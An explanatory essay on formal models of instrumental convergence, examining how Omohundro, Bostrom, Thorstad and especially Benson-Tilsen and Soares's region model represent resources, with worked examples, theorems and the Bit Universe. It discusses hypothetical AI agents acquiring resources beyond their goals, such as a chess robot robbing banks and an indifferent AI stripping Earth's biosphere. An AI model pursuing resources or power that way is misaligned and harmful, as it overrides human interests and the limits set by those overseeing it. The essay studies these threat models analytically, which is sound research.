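# How formal models of instrumental convergence represent resources

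## What a formal model of resources has to explain

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with a wide range of final goals, meaning things they value for their own sake, have reason to pursue the same means. Someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to build a cathedral may share no final goal, but both will have to raise money. Writers on artificial intelligence took up the idea because it might let them predict the behavior of a machine whose goals nobody knows. Resources have been a standard example of a shared means from early on. Several people have since tried to state the idea mathematically, which requires a definition of a resource that the informal arguments do not supply.

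The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. He argued that every computation and physical action takes up space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). He concluded, "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources," as quoted in *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment.

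The running example was a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. It needs computers to run its algorithms and could spend money on chess books and tutors. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains that the robot therefore has reason to acquire computing power and money, by breaking into computers and robbing banks if nothing in its goal counts against that. Unlike the four physical inputs, money is useful because other people hand things over in exchange for it, and that needs a separate argument.

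Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) states the claim in the wording that later authors usually quote. Bostrom's thesis is that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and a person can file a tax return because it serves most of their goals without feeling any urge to do it.

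Resource acquisition is the last of the five means Bostrom discusses, after self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement and better technology. The value of matter and energy depends on what an agent can turn them into, and mature technology could let it turn them into almost anything, including faster or longer computation, backup systems, defences and new lives. Such technology would also make resources easier to acquire, since an agent could start settling a large part of the observable universe by building one self-reproducing space probe. Bostrom grants that the case is weaker for an agent without the technology to gather or convert raw materials easily, which may do better not to invest in more of them, and that a latecomer may find rivals already holding everything within reach.

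### Usefulness and pursuit

Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims that Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would make success more likely for many goals in many situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. An agent with several goals can therefore reject a means that is useful for one goal because of the others. Thorstad adds that justifying fears of catastrophe requires a much stronger claim than Goal Pursuit, namely that agents would pursue such means to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

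Even an agent with a single goal may pass up a useful means because a better one is available. In Arbital's example, a traveller who wants to get to San Francisco could buy a plane ticket for $20,000, but someone else is selling one for $400. To show that agents will choose a means, one has to compare it with the best alternative, not just with doing nothing. The Arbital entry treats "acquire resources" as a fairly safe prediction, because the phrase is so general that its opposite is unlikely to be the better plan. "Acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" is not a safe prediction at all. However, the broader the phrase, the less one learns from it about which resource the agent will want, or how much.

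### A robot with a battery

Formal models make such comparisons using a small set of terms. A toy example from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, is enough to introduce most of them. In the example, a robot with a rechargeable battery collects empty soda cans in an office.

In a Markov decision process, or MDP, an agent collects reward over time in a setting defined by states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state is a description of the situation that includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The robot has two states, high charge and low charge. An action is something the agent can do in a state. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when its charge is low, return to its base and recharge. Transition probabilities give the chance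 of each next state after each action. Searching may run a high battery down to low or a low battery flat, and someone has to rescue and recharge the robot if its battery goes flat. Waiting uses no charge. A reward is a number the agent receives at each step, here one for every can and minus three for a rescue.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state (or, in some versions, a probability to each action in each state). The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much, and so on. The usual aim, as in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), is a policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards. The optimal value of a state is the highest such sum that an agent can expect from that state.

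The textbook doesn't specify the robot's numbers. Suppose that a successful search brings in 2 cans on average, a step of waiting brings in 1, and every search has an even chance of running the battery down a level, from high to low or from low to flat. With a high charge, the robot should then always search. With a low charge, searching loses half a can on average, so the choice is between waiting and recharging. If the robot recharges, it gives up the one can it would have collected by waiting, but it starts the next step with a high charge instead of a low one. The gain from this is the difference between the optimal values of the two charge states, multiplied by γ.

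| Discount factor | Optimal value, high charge | Optimal value, low charge | Gain from recharging | Cost | Best action at low charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 1.24 | 1 | recharge |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 1 | wait |

The switch comes at γ = 2/3. Below that, the robot searches until its battery runs low and then waits forever. This impatient robot never recharges, even though its prospects are better with a high battery than with a low one. Goal Realization therefore holds while Goal Pursuit fails, and the failure has nothing to do with moral scruples.

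The value of charge depends as much on the robot's final goal as on its patience. If the robot earned one unit of reward for every step it spent waiting and nothing for cans, the two charge levels would have the same optimal value, so charge would be useless to it.

Other models use a utility function instead of step-by-step rewards. The function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is to the agent. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, motivated this with a robot that likes both chess and checkers and has to weigh one against the other. In Tarsney (2025), *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, each plan open to the agent produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. The agent picks the lottery with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. In both kinds of model, the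 reward or utility function represents the agent's final goal.

This vocabulary consists of states, actions, probabilities and numbers that represent goals. It has no term for resources, so anyone who wants to prove a theorem about resources has to define them using the existing terms or add a new one.

### Five tests

The informal arguments lean on five properties, sometimes without mentioning them, and a general-purpose means in the full sense would have them all:

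1. It helps with many different goals.
2. An agent can move it from one use to another.
3. Using it leaves less of it, or holding it keeps others from using it.
4. Having more of it never hurts.
5. An agent can build up a stock of it.

"Many" in the first of these requires a way of counting goals. Arbital's entry proposes taking all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple language, keeping those that work as manageable utility functions, and asking whether the best plan one can find for at least 90% of them involves the means being considered. The entry describes this threshold as arbitrary. Tarsney instead draws a utility function at random from any distribution that does not favour some outcomes over others in advance. Both approaches make the claim about a majority of goals, so it allows exceptions. For example, a person who treasures one particular oak tree will not cut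 it down for wood, even if many other goals would recommend it. Tarsney also uses the term "all-purpose resource" for something that helps its holder whatever the holder's final goal is, and gives money, energy and compute as examples. This is a stronger property, and Tarsney concedes that attributing it to real resources takes quite a bit of idealization.

Helping with many goals does not make a thing transferable between them. Good eyesight is useful for reading and for driving, but nobody can withdraw some of it from the one and put it into the other. Omohundro's "resource balance principle" depends on exactly this kind of transfer. If another unit of some resource would add more expected utility in one part of a system than in another, the system gains by shifting a unit across, and it should go on shifting until the marginal contributions are equal. For an amount $r_1$ in one use and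 $r_2$ in another, the condition is

$$\frac{\partial EU}{\partial r_1} = \frac{\partial EU}{\partial r_2},$$

where $EU$ is expected utility. The equation makes sense only if the same stuff can serve in both places. Bostrom's appeal to mature technology does the corresponding work for matter and energy, since it is technology that would let an agent turn them to whatever use it likes.

The third property covers two features that often occur together but need not: being used up, and excluding other uses. Fuel is gone after someone burns it. A plot of land survives being built on, but two houses cannot stand on the same spot. Economists call the second feature rivalry, meaning that one use or user excludes another at the same time. An algorithm has neither feature, since it does not wear out and any number of machines can run copies of it. It may well be the most useful thing an agent owns,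 and Bostrom accordingly treats knowledge and technology under headings of their own. Rivalry matters because it makes one agent's gain another's loss. Omohundro relies on it in arguing that agents will want to acquire resources early, partly to use them for longer and partly to stop others from using them.

That more never hurts looks like the safest of the five, and in one sense it is close to trivial. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the general result. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of policies open to an agent and $\Pi_2$ a larger set that contains all of them, at the same values and with no added cost. Then

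$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \;\geq\; \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi),$$

where $V$ is expected value and "sup" stands, in effect, for the best value the agent can attain. Whatever was best before is still there. The result applies to a resource only under free disposal, the assumption that an agent can leave resources unused at no cost. Real stockpiles need storage and guards. Bostrom makes a parallel point about information: in the standard models its value is never negative, but those models assume, among other things, that other agents cannot see what one knows.

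Having more resources is also different from acquiring them. Acquisition may take time, change the surroundings or provoke a response, and the calculation has to include all of these, as emphasized in the 2026 paper. The impatient robot, for example, loses by making the trip to recharge, though it would lose nothing if its battery were already full.

Finally, accumulation requires that saved resources last and that the agent has room to store them. The can-collecting robot soon runs out of room, because its battery has only two levels and it gains nothing by going to its base when it is at the upper one. Bostrom's agents have no such ceiling. Even an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips could then use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent has a reason to keep acquiring resources as long as doing so has no relevant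 downside and it has nothing better to do. Likewise, an agent that cares only about its home planet could use distant resources to defend it.

Omohundro's list of basic resources includes time. An agent can get more time by surviving longer or by running on faster hardware, but it cannot store time as it can store fuel. A theorem about things that an agent stores and spends will therefore not automatically cover all four items on the list.

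Modellers represent resources in two ways. Some include them explicitly, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares do in their region model, where an agent allocates resources among independent regions of a universe. Others leave resources out of the model and infer them from the options that a situation leaves open. Turner and colleagues' POWER, which averages a position's value over many possible goals, is relevant to resources in this second way.

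A model can represent the battery's charge as a number or leave it implicit in the states. The textbook doesn't treat charge as an amount. Its "high" and "low" are just names for two states from which different things can happen, and the calculation would come out the same if they were called "indoors" and "outdoors". A modeller who represents charge as a number can stipulate that searching uses it up and that a bigger battery holds more, but this assumes those properties without explaining them. Leaving the charge implicit requires fewer assumptions, but the modeller then has to say how to recognise a resource among the states.

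## Resources as what an agent needs in order to act

A model can make resources explicit by giving the agent a stock of things it needs before it can act. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) does this in its region model. Thorstad notes that most later theorems about power-seeking build on Turner and colleagues' model instead, so the region model remains the main example of the explicit approach.

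The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director, announced the work in *New paper* and said one of the model's strengths is that it makes few assumptions about an AI system's architecture. But the model makes quite specific assumptions about the world, and Tarsney lists the division into regions, the rules by which each region changes, and the way allocated resources generate new ones. The authors say that their theorems are not mathematically difficult, so most of the substance is in the definitions.

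### Regions, tokens and actions

The universe has $n$ regions. At each time step, region $i$ is in some state $s_i$, and the agent chooses an action $a_i$ for every region at once. A region's next state depends only on its current state and on the agent's action there:

$$s_i^{t+1} = T_i(a_i^t, s_i^t).$$

This rule contains no probabilities, so the agent knows exactly where each plan will lead.

The agent also has a pool of resources. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of all resources that could ever be available to it. The pool at step $t$, written $R^t$, is a subset of $\mathcal{R}$. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the members of $\mathcal{R}$ resources, but "tokens" is a better word, since each one is a separate item with its own identity. At every step the agent may allocate a set of tokens $R_i^t$ to each region $i$. These sets must be disjoint, so no token goes to two regions at the same step.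 The agent can also leave tokens unallocated.

What the agent can do in a region depends on what it allocates there. For every set of tokens $R$, the model specifies a set $A_i(R)$ of actions that are available in region $i$. An agent that allocates nothing can always take an action called HALT. (The paper's list of conditions for a feasible plan has the whole pool $R^t$ in place of the allocation $R_i^t$. This looks like a slip, because the agent could then act in a region without allocating anything to it.)

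Another function, $T_i^R$, gives the tokens that region $i$ returns after the step. It depends on the tokens allocated there, the action and the region's state. The next pool is

$$R^{t+1} = \Big(R^t \setminus \bigcup_i R_i^t\Big) \cup \bigcup_i T_i^R(R_i^t, a_i^t, s_i^t).$$

The agent keeps everything it did not allocate and adds whatever the regions return. It loses any token that it allocates to a region and the region doesn't return.

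A complete plan, or strategy, specifies the actions and allocations at every step and ends with HALT in every region. Its utility is the sum of the regions' utilities in the final state,

$$U(\bar{s}) = \sum_i U_i(s_i),$$

and the agent picks a feasible plan that makes this sum as large as possible. Nothing that happens along the way counts. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates the model with utility added up over all time steps, which would give the agent a reason to hurry that it lacks in the original.

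### Two steps at a river

Suppose an agent wants a bridge. There are two regions: a forest, which is either standing or felled, and a river, which is either open or bridged. The river contributes a utility of 1 if it is bridged and 0 if it is open. The forest contributes 0 either way, so the agent is indifferent to it. The agent starts with a chainsaw, a can of fuel and a coil of rope, and the rules are as follows:

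- If the agent allocates the chainsaw and the fuel to the standing forest, it can fell the trees. The forest then returns the chainsaw and a load of timber.
- If the agent allocates the timber and the rope to the river, it can build the bridge. The river then returns nothing.
- Any other allocation permits only HALT, which returns whatever the agent allocated.

| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
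| Pool at the start | chainsaw, fuel, rope | chainsaw, rope, timber |
| To the forest | chainsaw, fuel | nothing |
| To the river | nothing | timber, rope |
| Unallocated | rope | chainsaw |
| Actions | fell the trees; HALT at the river | HALT in the forest; build the bridge |
| Returned | chainsaw, timber | nothing |
| Pool at the end | chainsaw, rope, timber | chainsaw |

The agent then halts everywhere, with a utility of 1. It needed two steps because the timber joined the pool only after the first step. The rope stayed in the pool during that step without any action to keep it there.

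The leftover chainsaw adds nothing to the agent's utility, because utility depends on the regions' states and not on the pool. Resources in this model are therefore purely instrumental. The authors do not say so, but it follows from their definition of utility. To model a miser who values gold for its own sake, one would have to put the gold in a region, for example as part of the state of a vault. The gold would then no longer be in the pool, and the miser would need an action to take it out before spending it.

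### Technology, travel and computing power

The chainsaw in the example follows the paper's suggestion for representing technology, meaning machines and techniques that convert some resources into others. Certain actions replace input tokens with output tokens, and the agent can take them only if it has the tokens that represent the necessary technology. For the agent to keep the technology, the region has to return the technology's token after each use.

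Chemists would call such a thing a catalyst. *A mathematical theory of resources* (Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens, 2014) defines the term for resources in general: $c$ is a catalyst if $a$ alone cannot be turned into $b$, but $a$ and $c$ together can be turned into $b$ and $c$. The chainsaw is a catalyst for turning fuel into timber. A single catalyst is enough for any number of conversions because it remains after each one.

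*Network Models from Petri Nets with Catalysts* (Baez, Foley and Moeller, 2019) gives an example with vehicles. A Petri net is a diagram of places that hold tokens and transitions that turn some tokens into others. In the example, a jeep takes people from a base to the shore two at a time, and a boat takes them on to an island one at a time. Each vehicle returns after its trip. With a jeep and no boat, people at the base can get only as far as the shore. Adding a boat lets them reach the island, but adding a second boat changes nothing. The boats are interchangeable, and the formalism does not distinguish two boats making one trip each from one boat making two.

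In the region model, by contrast, tokens have identities and time passes in steps, so an agent with two chainsaws could fell two forests at once. This advantage is limited because only the final state counts and the model has no deadline (one proof adds steps to the end of a finished plan). An agent with one chainsaw can therefore use it in one forest after another and often reach the same final state. Extra machines matter if an action needs several together, or if the regions change by themselves while the agent is busy elsewhere.

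Techniques fit the encoding less well than machines do. An agent that knows how to make steel would have to allocate that knowledge to one region at a time, like a furnace, although real knowledge can be used anywhere at once. A modeller can get around this by adding an action that copies the token representing the knowledge, or by giving the agent one token for every region. The authors don't discuss the problem.

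The model represents space travel by making the agent's actions in distant regions have no effect until it has obtained and used up the tokens that stand for the prerequisites of getting there. The definitions leave the details to the modeller. For example, Mars might start in a state called "unreached", in which only a launch changes anything. An agent that allocates a rocket and propellant to Mars can launch, which uses up both and changes the state to "reached". From then on, its other actions there work normally. The region's state has to record the arrival because the rocket is no longer in the pool.

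After the landing, the agent could allocate its chainsaw to Mars at one step and to a forest on Earth at the next. Allocation consumes nothing and takes no time, because the pool has no location. This again follows from the definitions, though the authors don't assert it. A modeller who wanted each trip to use up resources could require propellant for every action on Mars. That requirement would be part of the rules for individual actions, and the allocation itself would still consume nothing.

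Computing power is the hardest resource to represent this way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a setting in which the agent's actions normally have effects only every hundred turns, but more often once it acquires certain resources. They call this "somewhat ad hoc". It lets the agent act faster but doesn't improve its reasoning. The agent already finds the best of all feasible plans, however many there are, so more computing power couldn't improve its choice. Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to acquire computers because good moves are hard to find, but the agent in this model has no such difficulty. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient. They propose extending the model to agents with limited reasoning, which might reveal an incentive to acquire computing power.

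### Why more never hurts

Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim that resources are "never detrimental", because they can only add to an agent's freedom of action. The definitions bear this out for tokens in the pool. Compare two agents that face the same regions in the same states, one with a pool $R^0$ and the other with a larger pool $Q^0$ that contains all of $R^0$. The richer agent can copy every allocation and action of the poorer one and leave its extra tokens alone. Let $X^t$ be the tokens that both of them allocate at step $t$, and $Y^t$ the tokens that the regions return. If $Q^t$ contains $R^t$, then

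$$Q^{t+1} = (Q^t \setminus X^t) \cup Y^t \;\supseteq\; (R^t \setminus X^t) \cup Y^t = R^{t+1}.$$

The richer agent can therefore keep copying until the end and reach the same final state with the same utility, unless it finds a better use for the extra tokens. The proof of the paper's first lemma uses a similar induction.

The argument depends on free disposal. In the region model, this comes from the first term of the rule for the next pool, which carries over every unallocated token unchanged, so tokens in the pool never decay, get lost or need guarding. The paper states the rule but does not discuss how much it assumes.

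The paper does not require a larger allocation of tokens to permit every action that a smaller one permits. For example, a modeller could stipulate that an agent with a chainsaw, fuel and a lit torch in the forest can only halt. The agent could avoid this restriction by leaving the torch in the pool.

The regions also cannot respond to what is in the pool, because each region's response depends only on the agent's action and the region's own current state, and neither includes tokens the agent is holding in reserve. In reality, a stockpile can attract thieves or prompt neighbours to arm themselves. In the model, acquiring weapons might provoke a response, because that takes an action in some region, but the agent could then hold every weapon there is without provoking one until it used them.

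Other mathematical theories of resources do without free disposal. Fritz (2015), in *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids*, writes $x \geq y$ if someone can convert $x$ into $y$, and $x + y$ for having both together. With 0 standing for nothing at all, free disposal is the condition that

$$x \geq 0 \quad \text{for every resource } x,$$

meaning that one can always make a resource vanish. Fritz does not assume this, partly because of things like nuclear waste, which the owner cannot simply ignore after throwing them away. The condition would also rule out conservation laws. Chemical reactions preserve the number of hydrogen atoms, so a chemist cannot convert hydrogen into nothing. Some resources do not even have a clear sign: lead is useful for making batteries, but it is also toxic.

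The region model can represent nuclear waste as part of a region's state, such as "contaminated", that lowers the region's utility or interferes with later actions there, but not as a token that harms its holder. The modeller must therefore decide beforehand which things can become a burden. Lead, for example, would need a token for the metal in the warehouse and a separate change of state for the metal in the drinking water.

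### Tokens and amounts

The pool is a set, so it cannot contain the same token twice. If the agent already has a token called "timber" and a second forest returns another token called "timber", the union contains only one, so the second load of wood is not counted.

Coecke and colleagues distinguish resources that are "quantity-like", such as food, from those that are not, such as proficiency in arithmetic. Two apples and three apples make five apples, but a group's proficiency is that of its best member, so combining two levels of proficiency gives the higher one. In a quantity-like theory, if two combinations are worth the same and have one part in common, the remaining parts must also be worth the same. The union of sets fails this test, so unless the modeller takes precautions, tokens combine like proficiency rather than food. For example, timber combined with timber gives the same pool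 as timber combined with nothing, although a load of timber is worth more than nothing.

Taking the union of sets of resources works like adding if every unit has its own name, such as "timber 1" and "timber 2", and no name comes up twice. In the paper's Bit Universe example, the agent gains one unit of energy for each bit it burns, but the authors do not explain how to represent these units in a set. One solution is to name each unit after its bit, since a bit burns only once. A solar panel is harder to represent because it has to supply a unit with a new name at every step, so the state of its region must keep count of the units already supplied. The authors also assume that all sets are finite, so the panel must eventually run out of new names.

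Representing each unit of a resource as a separate token makes the model much larger. An agent that can hold up to ten interchangeable cans of fuel has eleven possible amounts, from zero to ten. If each can is a separate token, the agent can hold any of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sets of cans, and the modeller has to specify the available actions for each set.

Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that search for sequences of actions, have measured how the representation of a resource affects the size of a planning problem. *The GRT Planning System* (2011) describes a planner tested on delivery problems in which a truck needs a unit of fuel from each city it leaves. The standard version of these problems has a separate name for every fuel level and a list giving their order. The planner's designers replaced the names with numbers, which reduced the number of possible actions from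 3,596 to 1,200 in one problem and from 150 to 48 in a smaller one. Adding more fuel levels enlarges the version with names without limit but doesn't change the size of the version with numbers.

*Imperfect Match* (2011), a commentary on a planning language, distinguishes unary resources such as trucks and tools, capacity resources such as power, and consumable resources such as fuel. The region model can express all three. A truck is one token that comes back after use, and fuel consists of tokens that do not. A ten-kilowatt power supply can be ten tokens that all come back after each step, so several regions can share it up to the limit. *Imperfect Match* also warns that a language may be able to express something without expressing it naturally. This applies to amounts in the region model, where a budget of a million dollars would take a million tokens, or a hundred million if cents matter.

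### The five tests

The region model captures most of the properties that informal arguments attribute to resources, but it matters whether a property follows from the definitions or from the modeller's later choices.

| Property | Result in the region model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Helps with many goals | Possible, but not guaranteed | The modeller's choice of which tokens permit which actions |
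| Moves between uses | Yes, at no cost | The definitions; the authors do not comment on it |
| Gets used up or excludes other uses | Exclusion always, within a step; using up is optional | The authors require disjoint allocations; the modeller decides what regions return |
| More never hurts | Yes, for tokens in the pool | The authors state it, and it follows from the definitions |
| Can build up | Yes, but amounts need distinct tokens | The definitions; the authors do not comment on it |

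The entry on exclusion covers only half of what rivalry usually means. Two regions cannot have the same token at the same step, but there is only one pool, and it belongs to one agent. Anyone else in the universe is part of some region's state. The authors say the model can handle other agents only if the agent has a general way to predict the consequences of its actions in the regions where they live. If the agent takes timber from a forest, the model does not record that somebody else now has less, unless the modeller writes this into the forest's state.

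The model's result is weakest on the first property, which is the one instrumental convergence is about. The model takes one utility function at a time, with no distribution over utility functions or other way of counting goals. The authors claim only that resources have positive value if the agent's best strategy includes an action it can take only with them. In the example, rope has value for an agent that wants a bridge, but none for an agent that only wants the forest felled.

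A modeller could easily add a token that permits every action in every region. Such a token would be close to an all-purpose resource, though it would not help an agent already content with how things were going to turn out. But its usefulness would be an assumption of the model. Whether steel or electricity comes close to being an all-purpose resource depends on how many different things people and machines can do with it, and the modeller has to settle that when writing down the sets $A_i(R)$, before proving any theorem.

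## Why an agent with local goals still takes resources from everywhere

The agent that wanted a bridge didn't care about the forest, but felled it for timber. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built the region model to study such cases, in which an agent cares about one part of the universe and might seem to have no reason to touch the rest. They prove three theorems about when an agent takes tokens from a region whose state matters little or not at all to it. The theorems are their reply to claims like that of the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that powerful machines would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant.

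### Null actions and lunches

An action is null if the region returns nothing except tokens that the agent allocated to it:

$$T_i^R(R_i, a_i, s_i) \subseteq R_i.$$

A null action can use up tokens and completely change the region's state, but it cannot bring in new tokens. Every other action is non-null. An action preserves resources if the region returns at least everything the agent allocated, which is the condition for a null action with $\supseteq$ in place of $\subseteq$.

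A cheap lunch is a course of action in one region that preserves resources at every step and includes at least one non-null action. The agent gets back whatever it put in each time, and at some point it gets something extra. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that requires no tokens at all. The forest can illustrate the differences, with a few more actions added:

| Action in the forest | Allocated | Returned | Null? | Preserves resources? |
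|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALT | nothing | nothing | yes | yes |
| Burn off the undergrowth | fuel | nothing | yes | no |
| Fell trees with a chainsaw | chainsaw, fuel | chainsaw, timber | no | no |
| Fell trees with a handsaw | handsaw | handsaw, timber | no | yes |
| Gather fallen wood by hand | nothing | timber | no | yes |

Felling trees with a handsaw is a cheap lunch, and gathering fallen wood is a free lunch. Felling trees with a chainsaw is neither, because it uses up fuel.

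A cheap lunch must also be compatible with the agent's plan, meaning that at every step the plan leaves the tokens the lunch requires unused in other regions. The handsaw lunch is compatible with any plan that doesn't need the handsaw at the river at the same time. A free lunch is compatible with every plan because it requires no tokens.

### From permitted to required

**Theorem 1.** Suppose that an agent is indifferent to a region and that a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of the agent's optimal plans. Then the agent has an optimal plan that includes a non-null action in that region.

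If the optimal plan already includes a non-null action in the region, there is nothing to prove. If it doesn't, the agent can replace its null actions there with the cheap lunch. The lunch returns all its tokens at every step, so the pool always contains everything it would have contained under the old plan. The agent can therefore act as before in every other region, and those regions end up in the same final states. The region with the lunch may end up in a different state, but the agent is indifferent to that, so the total utility is the same.

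This theorem only shows that the agent can take something without doing worse. The old plan is still optimal, and the paper gives no rule for choosing between equally good plans. If taking the surplus lowered the agent's utility even slightly, the agent would do better to leave the region alone.

A free lunch, however, is compatible with every plan, so the permission extends to every agent that is indifferent to the region, whatever it wants elsewhere. This is the closest the paper comes to a claim about many goals at once.

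**Theorem 2.** Let $u$ be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any tokens from region $i$. Suppose a cheap lunch in region $i$ is compatible with a plan $b$ in the other regions and provides the extra tokens for $b$ in time for $b$ to use them. If $U(b) > u$ and the agent is indifferent to region $i$, then every optimal plan includes a non-null action in region $i$.

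The proof compares two kinds of plan. Let $c$ be the utility of region $i$, which is the same in every state because the agent is indifferent. An agent that takes only null actions there gets no new tokens from it, so it can get at most $u$ from the other regions. An agent that eats the lunch and follows $b$ does better:

$$U(\text{taking}) = U(b) + c > u + c \geq U(\text{not taking}).$$

In the bridge example with a handsaw, $u$ is 0 because the agent has no timber of its own. With timber from the forest it can get 1, so every optimal plan takes something from the forest.

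**Theorem 3.** Suppose the agent cares about region $i$, but only to a limited extent. Let $\Delta u_i$ be the difference between the region's highest possible utility, $M_i$, and its lowest, $m_i$. If the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold and $U(b) > u + \Delta u_i$, then every optimal plan still includes a non-null action in region $i$.

Here the proof assumes the worst for the agent that takes and the best for the agent that doesn't:

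$$U(\text{taking}) \geq U(b) + m_i > u + \Delta u_i + m_i = u + M_i \geq U(\text{not taking}).$$

For example, if the agent valued a standing forest at 0.3 and a felled one at 0, it would still cut down the trees to build a bridge worth 1.

Theorems 2 and 3 guarantee only one non-null action, which could be the removal of a single log. In their discussion, Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that an indifferent agent will "strip that region of resources whenever doing so yields net resources". To show that the agent would clear a whole hillside, one has to show that each further log would also benefit it. A non-null action also need not enlarge the pool. It could use up ten tokens and return a different one, or return a copy of a token that the agent already holds.

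### The surplus is an assumption

All three theorems assume that a cheap lunch exists; they do not show that any region has a surplus to take. Theorems 2 and 3 also assume that the agent could use the proceeds to do something better elsewhere. A modeller can easily define a universe in which no region returns more than the agent puts in. All actions are then null, and the theorems do not apply.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that if some real actions produce more resources than they consume, and those resources let agents do various other things, then one can justifiably call such actions convergent instrumental goals. Whether such actions exist is an empirical question, but the two consider it implausible that stripping Earth's biosphere would consume more resources than it yields, given how much energy the biosphere holds.

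*But why would the AI kill us?*, a later essay by Soares, gives an informal version of the same test. In the essay, whether an indifferent AI would harvest the biosphere depends on whether the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to extract. The sun has more energy, but that doesn't matter because the AI can harvest both. The model gives the same answer to Tipler, that abundant resources elsewhere don't protect a region unless the agent has so much that more would be useless.

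The test in the essay is about the net gain, whereas the definition of a cheap lunch applies to every step. The definition can therefore exclude actions that "pay for themselves", even though cheap lunches are described that way. The example given is producing solar panels, which uses a lot of energy at first and recovers it later. Suppose the agent allocates ten units of energy to a desert and builds a panel. The energy is gone at the end of that step, so the action does not preserve resources and the project is not a cheap lunch, even if the panel later produces a thousand units.

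To fit the panel into the model, the modeller could make each time step long enough to include both the building and the repayment, though the region would then have to return the same ten tokens along with the new ones. Alternatively, the agent could build the panel with energy already stored in the desert. That energy is part of the region's state and never enters the pool, so the project would count as a free lunch.

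A better solution is to change the definition. The proofs use the preservation of resources only to make sure that the agent can carry out both parts of its plan together. The definition could instead require that the agent never run short of tokens it needs elsewhere while it waits for the return on its investment. All three theorems would still hold, and they would also cover the solar panel and the chainsaw. The drawback is that recognising a lunch would require checking the timing of the entire plan, not just one region and the tokens it receives.

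A related theorem relies on the same kind of assumption. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that a person values. For a system that recommends content, these might be advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. A robot optimizes an objective that includes only some of the attributes. If the state of the world settles, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower it a little further and use the room this creates to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

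This conclusion is much stronger than the conclusion that the agent takes one non-null action, and it follows from a stronger assumption. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that a single constraint limits all the attributes and that each attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows, so giving up some diversity always allows more revenue. In the region model, by contrast, a region may contain nothing the agent can use.

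### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with a toy model called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, in each region, the agent can burn a bit that is 0 or 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Burning requires no energy, so the agent can gain energy from any region that still has a 0 or a 1.

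The agent's utility is the number of 1s in the final state, with each 1 counted at the weight assigned to its region.

Suppose two regions have four bits each. Region $g$ starts as 0000 and has weight 1. Region $h$ starts as 0101 and has weight $w$. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves $h$ alone, the best it can do in $g$ is to burn two bits and use the energy to set the other two to 1. That gives it 2 from $g$, plus $2w$ for the two 1s already in $h$.

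It can always do better by interfering with $h$:

| Weight of $h$ | Final state of $g$ | Final state of $h$ | Utility | Utility if $h$ is left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to ½ | 1111 | XXXX | $4$ | $2 + 2w$ |
| ½ to 1 | 111X | X1X1 | $3 + 2w$ | $2 + 2w$ |
| above 1 | 1XXX | 1111 | $1 + 4w$ | $2 + 2w$ |

At $w = 0$ the agent is indifferent to $h$, so it burns all four bits there and uses the energy to set all of $g$ to 1. If it spares the two 1s in $h$, it is two units of energy short, so it has to burn one bit of $g$ and can set only three to 1. It then loses 1 unit of utility in $g$ but keeps $2w$ in $h$, so it does better by sparing them once $w$ exceeds ½.

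The two 0s in $h$ are still most useful as fuel. If the agent sets them to 1 instead of burning them, it gains $2w$ in $h$ but can set only one bit of $g$ instead of three, so this is better only when $w$ exceeds 1. Burning one 0 and setting the other gives $2 + 3w$, which is never better than both alternatives. At $w = 1$, all three options are worth 5.

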